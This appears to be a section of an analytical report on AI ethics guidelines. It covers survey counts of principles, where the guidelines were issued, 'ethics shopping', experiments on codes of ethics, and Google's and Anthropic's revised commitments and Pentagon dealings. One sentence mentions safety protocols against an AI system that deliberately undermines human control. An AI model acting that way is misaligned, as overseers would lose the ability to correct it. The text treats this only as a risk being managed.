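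Even specialists can misread these surveys. Corrêa and colleagues write that only 4 percent of Hagendorff's documents cite sustainability, but in the preprint they used, Hagendorff's row for "common good, sustainability, well-being" includes 15 of the 21 documents. The 4 percent figure seems to come from a different row, on hidden costs such as energy and poorly visible labour, which includes only one.

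Coding also hides differences within a category. For example, Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency, one from the Chinese technology company Tencent (2018) and the other from the consultancy PwC (2019), that differ even though both are coded as transparency.

Tencent calls for algorithmic audits and for explaining decisions "when appropriate". It also refers to a right to know and says users should learn the system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. PwC wants people to be able to look at the underlying models, explore the training data and see the reasoning behind each decision, with explanations adapted to the audience, from regulators to consumers. Corrêa and colleagues point out that, of the two, only Tencent mentions auditing and only PwC mentions tailored explanations. They also find that Tencent's wording expresses a right and a duty, while PwC's expresses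 neither. That is debatable, since PwC writes that people "must be enabled" to look inside.

Under Tencent's definition, an applicant refused by the invented lender could learn what the model is for and what its limits are, and an auditor might check it, but the lender could decide that explaining her own refusal was not "appropriate". Under PwC's, she should get the reasoning in terms she can follow, but the definition does not mention an audit. The two definitions illustrate Floridi's point about loose wording, because a lender with a model it cannot explain would have good reason to prefer Tencent's, and a survey would record the same principle whichever it adopted.

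### Where the guidelines came from

American and British issuers produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, or 40 percent. The preprint lists 20 American and 14 British documents, and the published article lists 21 and 13, because one foundation was moved from the British list to the American one. EU institutions and member states account for 19 documents and Japan for four. No African or South American country appears except through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues worried that richer countries were shaping the debate at the expense of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

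Corrêa and colleagues found a similar geographic concentration in a sample more than twice as large. Of their 200 documents, 58 were American and 24 were British, together 41 percent, and only seven were from Latin America.

Some of this imbalance comes from how the surveys searched. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that their results might lean towards English, and a guideline available only in Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese or Japanese could not have qualified. But Corrêa and colleagues could read Spanish and Portuguese and still found very little from Latin America, so language is unlikely to be the whole explanation there. Language may explain much more in China's case. The team could use Chinese guidelines only in translation, and China supplied 11 of the 200 documents, although it published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019.

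Corrêa and colleagues reject the conclusion that the missing countries are not paying attention to AI ethics, citing research and policy work in Africa that does not take the form of a list of principles. Their map therefore shows where institutions publish such lists in languages the team could read, not everywhere that people care about the ethics of AI.

### After the first wave

These surveys mostly describe a surge of guidelines published several years ago. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues analysed, 129 (64.5 percent) came out between 2017 and 2019, and 61 in 2018 alone. The later decline may partly reflect how the documents were collected, because one of the two inventories they started from, AlgorithmWatch's, went online in April 2019 and would have covered early documents best. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines*, a study of 70 documents from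 universities, campaign groups and companies (Franzke, 2022), also stops at 2020.

By 2025, researchers were reviewing the surveys themselves, as in *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025). *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, by Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), compares ten reviews from 2018 to 2024. Of the ten, the review by Corrêa and colleagues covers the most guidelines, with 200. The team calls its sample incomplete, so 200 is a minimum for the number of guidelines worldwide.

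Papademas and colleagues speak of a "saturation" of frameworks and find the familiar names on top again, among them transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. They also find that the leading principles line up well with the seven requirements of the EU expert group. Ten reviews pointing the same way sounds like strong confirmation, but it is weaker than it sounds:

- The reviews share material. Corrêa and colleagues drew on an inventory that came out of one of the other nine, by Yi Zeng and colleagues.
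- One team, led by Blair Attard-Frost, fixed its four principles in advance, so the number four was never a finding.
- The 93 items in the newest review, from 2024, are academic articles about auditing AI and not guidelines at all.
- The EU guidelines are themselves among the documents that Jobin and colleagues and Hagendorff surveyed, which makes some resemblance to the EU's list inevitable.

The agreement on names is well established for the first wave of guidelines but much less certain for later ones. Most of the documents behind these counts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their authors were thinking largely about systems that score, sort and predict. Guidelines for generative AI have to address invented facts and synthetic images, and guidelines for AI agents have to address software that spends money or sends messages on someone's behalf. These guidelines may well reuse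 the old headings. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, already have a category for truthfulness, though they mention it as a problem that people had little idea how to approach.

### From counts to motives

Surveys are good at finding gaps in the guidelines. Only two of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's table discuss hidden costs such as energy use and the labour of content moderators, and he found only two that explicitly address democratic control of AI. The reasons for these gaps are harder to establish. An issuer may have avoided an inconvenient subject, considered it somebody else's job, or never thought of it.

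Hagendorff noticed that the most frequent principles, such as accountability, fairness and privacy, are those for which engineers already had technical fixes or could develop them. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that transparency is popular for a similar reason, since organizations are more comfortable professing concern about a problem they have some idea how to solve than about workers' rights. If companies chose their principles because they already had the tools to address them, they were doing something close to ethics shopping.

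The counts fit that explanation, but they fit the opposite one about as well. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software used in American courts to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. A scandal like that could lead everyone writing guidelines to include fairness, and lead engineers to build tools for measuring bias. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know the order of events at each company, which the surveys do not record.

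A count also cannot show whether anyone uses a guideline. Jobin and colleagues found that 24 of their 84 documents were addressed to the issuer's own members, employees or similar groups, but this does not establish whether those people read them. Hagendorff asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers "No, most often not", but he has to look beyond his table for that answer because the table records only which topics the guidelines cover.

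## Whether organisations pick principles to suit their conduct

Researchers have studied how guidelines relate to conduct by comparing what companies, governments and campaign groups emphasise, interviewing people in and around technology firms, and testing whether reading a code of ethics changes people's decisions. Google and Anthropic have also revised their published commitments, so Floridi's definition can be checked against real events.

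### What each kind of issuer emphasises

If companies choose principles to suit their conduct, their lists should favour principles that demand little of them. Corrêa and colleagues found that governments most often named transparency (89.5 percent of their documents), civil society organisations named fairness (88.2 percent), and companies named the group that covers reliability, safety and security (87.5 percent). Reliability is an easy principle for a company to adopt because customers want it anyway and it rarely means giving up a product. Similarly, Jobin and colleagues noticed that companies mentioned discrimination less often than bias. Discrimination can lead to a lawsuit, while bias sounds like a fault that an engineer can fix.

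The same pattern could appear without ethics shopping. A company that builds a system is responsible for making it work, a government has to justify its decisions to citizens, and many campaign groups exist to fight unfair treatment. Each could in good faith stress the principles closest to its own role. The companies' preference for reliability is also modest. They issued about 48 of the 200 documents, and 42 of those named reliability. At the whole sample's rate of 78 percent, 37 would have done so.

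Ethics shopping does not easily explain why companies cite human rights, since a company looking for an undemanding list might be expected to leave them out. Corrêa and colleagues report from Fjeld's survey that 88 percent of companies' documents mentioned human rights, compared with 46 percent of governments'. But Fjeld's sample had only eight corporate documents, so 88 percent means seven, and a company can endorse human rights without accepting any duty that a court would enforce.

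### What people in and around the firms report

*Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) draws on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019. Taylor and Dencik observed and interviewed people at technology firms, including mobile network operators and data analytics consultancies, and took part in industry and policy events. The final eight or nine interviews (the paper gives both numbers) focused on data ethics. The interviewees, all based or working in Europe, included civil society leaders, an ethicist and corporate employees.

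Taylor and Dencik write that ethics shopping "is common", and that firms cherry-pick from data protection and ethics principles to make guidelines fit their behaviour. They name no firm there, give no count, and cite only Floridi's definition in their footnote. Some of their sources did not want to be identified, which may explain the missing examples, but readers still cannot check the claim.

Their more specific evidence is that guidelines tended to appear when a firm's reputation was suffering and regulation was possible. The Dutch bank ING announced a data ethics council after well-publicised missteps over reusing customers' data. Facebook set up an ethics working group in 2016, after using data in several ways that its users had not expected. In both cases the conduct came before the standard, as Floridi's definition requires. But a company that had honestly learned from a scandal would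 also write its principles afterwards, so we have to look at what the company then let those principles change. Facebook's review in 2016 and 2017 excluded the company's labour practices.

Palantir, an American data analytics company, comes closer to ethics shopping. Its ethics statement emphasised privacy by design, human involvement in decisions and openness to oversight. Taylor and Dencik consider these principles credible, but critics mainly objected to Palantir's customers and what its software helped them do, and the principles addressed neither. Courtney Bowman, co-director of Palantir's privacy and civil liberties team, told Taylor and Dencik that the ethics process helped the company recruit people who would otherwise have refused to work there. He also called it "a real credible effort". When they asked whether his team or the company's board of outside scholars could veto any of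 its activities, he said he "wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto". His answers suggest that the process had limited power over the business, but they don't show how Palantir chose its principles.

The ethics committee at Google's DeepMind Health was less restricted. It worked without confidentiality agreements and could hire its own researchers. It publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health could stop its parent company from using patients' data for profit. The committee ended in 2018, the year Google absorbed DeepMind Health.

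A later survey of software developers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), points to a more ordinary reason why conduct falls short of principles. Of 22 respondents who prioritised meeting deadlines, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of 25 who prioritised investors' expectations. The groups are small and the results are self-reported. Still, a company under such pressure could break its principles without having chosen them to suit its conduct.

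### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

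McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between participants who had seen the ACM code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled a real dispute over an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to download data to a personal drive to work at home, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not seen it.

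Hagendorff used this experiment to support his view that guidelines rarely affect decisions, but it isn't enough evidence on its own. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's intentions rather than their behaviour, and that a larger sample might have revealed a difference. They also could not imitate a workplace where managers enforce a code.

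A second trial had a similar result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) showed a multimedia version of the ACM code to some of 225 IT students and professionals and found no measurable effect on their answers. They recommend testing more active kinds of exposure. One result from the 2018 experiment suggests that knowing about a real scandal might work better. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed cars to cheat emissions tests, and none of them would write test-evading software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. However, students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

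Neither trial tested ethics shopping, because participants had no choice of codes. But the results suggest why a firm might not bother with it. If people can read a demanding code and still decide as they would have anyway, bluewashing with somebody else's code takes less effort than searching for a more convenient one.

### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It published its AI principles days after confirming that decision, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

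Alongside its seven objectives, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. It also said that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

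Google had plenty of published lists to draw on by then, and its own list fitted a decision it had already made, which was to stop the work people were objecting to. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the episode left Google wary of any project for the American defence industry. A standard that follows a change of conduct and helps to make it last is nearly the opposite of what Floridi meant by ethics shopping. However, the wording left Google room to argue that the main purpose of analysing footage is not to injure anyone.

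In February 2025 Google replaced the list with three "core tenets", introduced in a blog post titled *Responsible AI*: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google dropped the four exclusions but still promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. To explain the change, it cited the spread of AI to billions of users, the common frameworks that other bodies had since published, and a global competition in which it said democracies should lead. It wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

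Critics saw Google's change to its AI principles as a retreat. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) describes the new reference to human rights as "almost meaningless" compared with the old ban. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, treats the change as a broken promise. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that it came just weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

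Google had other standards to choose from in 2025, since it named several of them, and it openly revised its own. It is harder to show that the conduct came before the revision. The clearest example of conduct that the old list might have ruled out came more than a year later, in late April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Floridi's definition covers attempts to justify strategies as well as actions, so the revision could still qualify if Google had already decided by February 2025 to seek such work. Only internal records could show when it decided.

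In a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a former employee alleges that relevant conduct began earlier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reports that someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division in July 2024 for help making Gemini better at identifying objects such as drones and armoured vehicles. The complaint alleges that Google helped. Google denies the allegations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google Faces Ethics Controversy Over Gemini Support for Israeli Defense Contractor*. If they are true, Google was breaking its principles about seven months before it loosened them, which is the order of events Floridi describes. Even so, one support request would be weak evidence of why a company of that size rewrote its principles.

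Google gave changes in technology and geopolitics as its reasons for the revision, and did not present it as a defence of anything it was already doing. The announcement is not enough to establish whether those reasons are sincere, convenient or both.

Google's later conduct is mixed. Under the 2026 agreement its technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect those limits. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. If the review was the reason, Google's ethics process could still lead it to give up business a year after it dropped the exclusions.

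### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This revised its own standard, but does not by itself establish ethics shopping. Because the commitments concerned future conduct, evidence of shopping would have to show that Anthropic was already building, or had decided to build, something it would have had to hold back under them. A company might sincerely conclude that pausing alone achieves little while its rivals carry on, although the same conclusion would also suit a company that had no wish to pause.

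Anthropic kept a different commitment when it refused to drop restrictions from its Pentagon contract. The Trump administration blacklisted the company that same February, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon told the military and defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The refusal is hard to explain if Anthropic chose its standards only to suit its business, unless it expected its reputation for principle to be worth more than the contract. How a company handles one commitment is therefore a poor guide to its ethics as a whole.

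Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the cynicism that such cases encourage. She uses "ethics bashing" to mean reducing ethics to a communications strategy, or to devices such as ethics boards and self-regulation, and then dismissing it. She defends moral philosophy as a way of questioning any practice, including those of companies.

Google's principles were useful to its critics. In September 2024 the digital rights group EFF (2024) wrote to the company about its work for Israel and held it to its promise on surveillance. The whistleblower's complaint relied on the same principles. After Google revised them, Amnesty International referred to a "facade of self-regulation" in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, but it also urged Google to reverse the changes, so it evidently thought the old text was worth having. Critics can no longer quote the exclusions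 as current policy, which is a loss whatever Google's motives were.

### Whether a common standard ended the choice

Floridi hoped that the EU's 2019 guidelines would make ethics shopping more obvious. Other shared texts followed, including the OECD's principles a month later and a UNESCO recommendation in 2021. None of them binds companies, and Google's 2025 revision suggests that they can even make it easier to drop a commitment. In the post where it removed its exclusions, Google welcomed the frameworks from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies as "common baseline principles". It did not replace its own list with any of them.

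Companies now also choose or write more technical documents to guide their conduct. Google reported that it now based its annual responsible AI report on a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. On the day it revised its principles, it also updated its Frontier Safety Framework, its own protocols for risks such as the theft of powerful models or a system that deliberately undermines human control. These documents are more specific than principles such as "fairness", and they may do more for safety. But a company can manage risks carefully under either framework and still sell AI to an army, so neither replaces a promise not to build weapons.

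Companies also helped shape the common standard. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU's expert group, told the European Parliament in 2019 that the group had worked for months on "non-negotiable red lines" for AI. He said industry members then insisted that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" could appear in the document. Taylor and Dencik cite his testimony as an example of industry capturing the starting point of ethical debate. This is one member's account, but if it is accurate, companies could get a more comfortable standard by changing the common one rather than choosing among several.

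Companies have less choice about laws than about principles, because they cannot escape a legal duty by publishing different principles. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI outright, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. But the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the argument over Google's weapons pledge. Governments showed limited interest in binding rules in the first wave of guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues found such rules in only 18.7 percent of government documents, and they cite a paper in which 14 EU countries favoured soft law.

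A company can also work in a country with laxer rules. Floridi gives the example of self-driving cars. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to be in control of a vehicle at all times, and he argues that most of the research took place in the United States because it is not a party to the convention. That may well have contributed, but many of the companies developing the cars were American, which presumably also contributed. It is therefore hard to tell whether companies chose the United States for its laxer rules or were already based there.

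Customers can also choose suppliers by the restrictions they impose. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that on the available evidence Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. The Pentagon could therefore do without Anthropic, whose restrictions it disliked.
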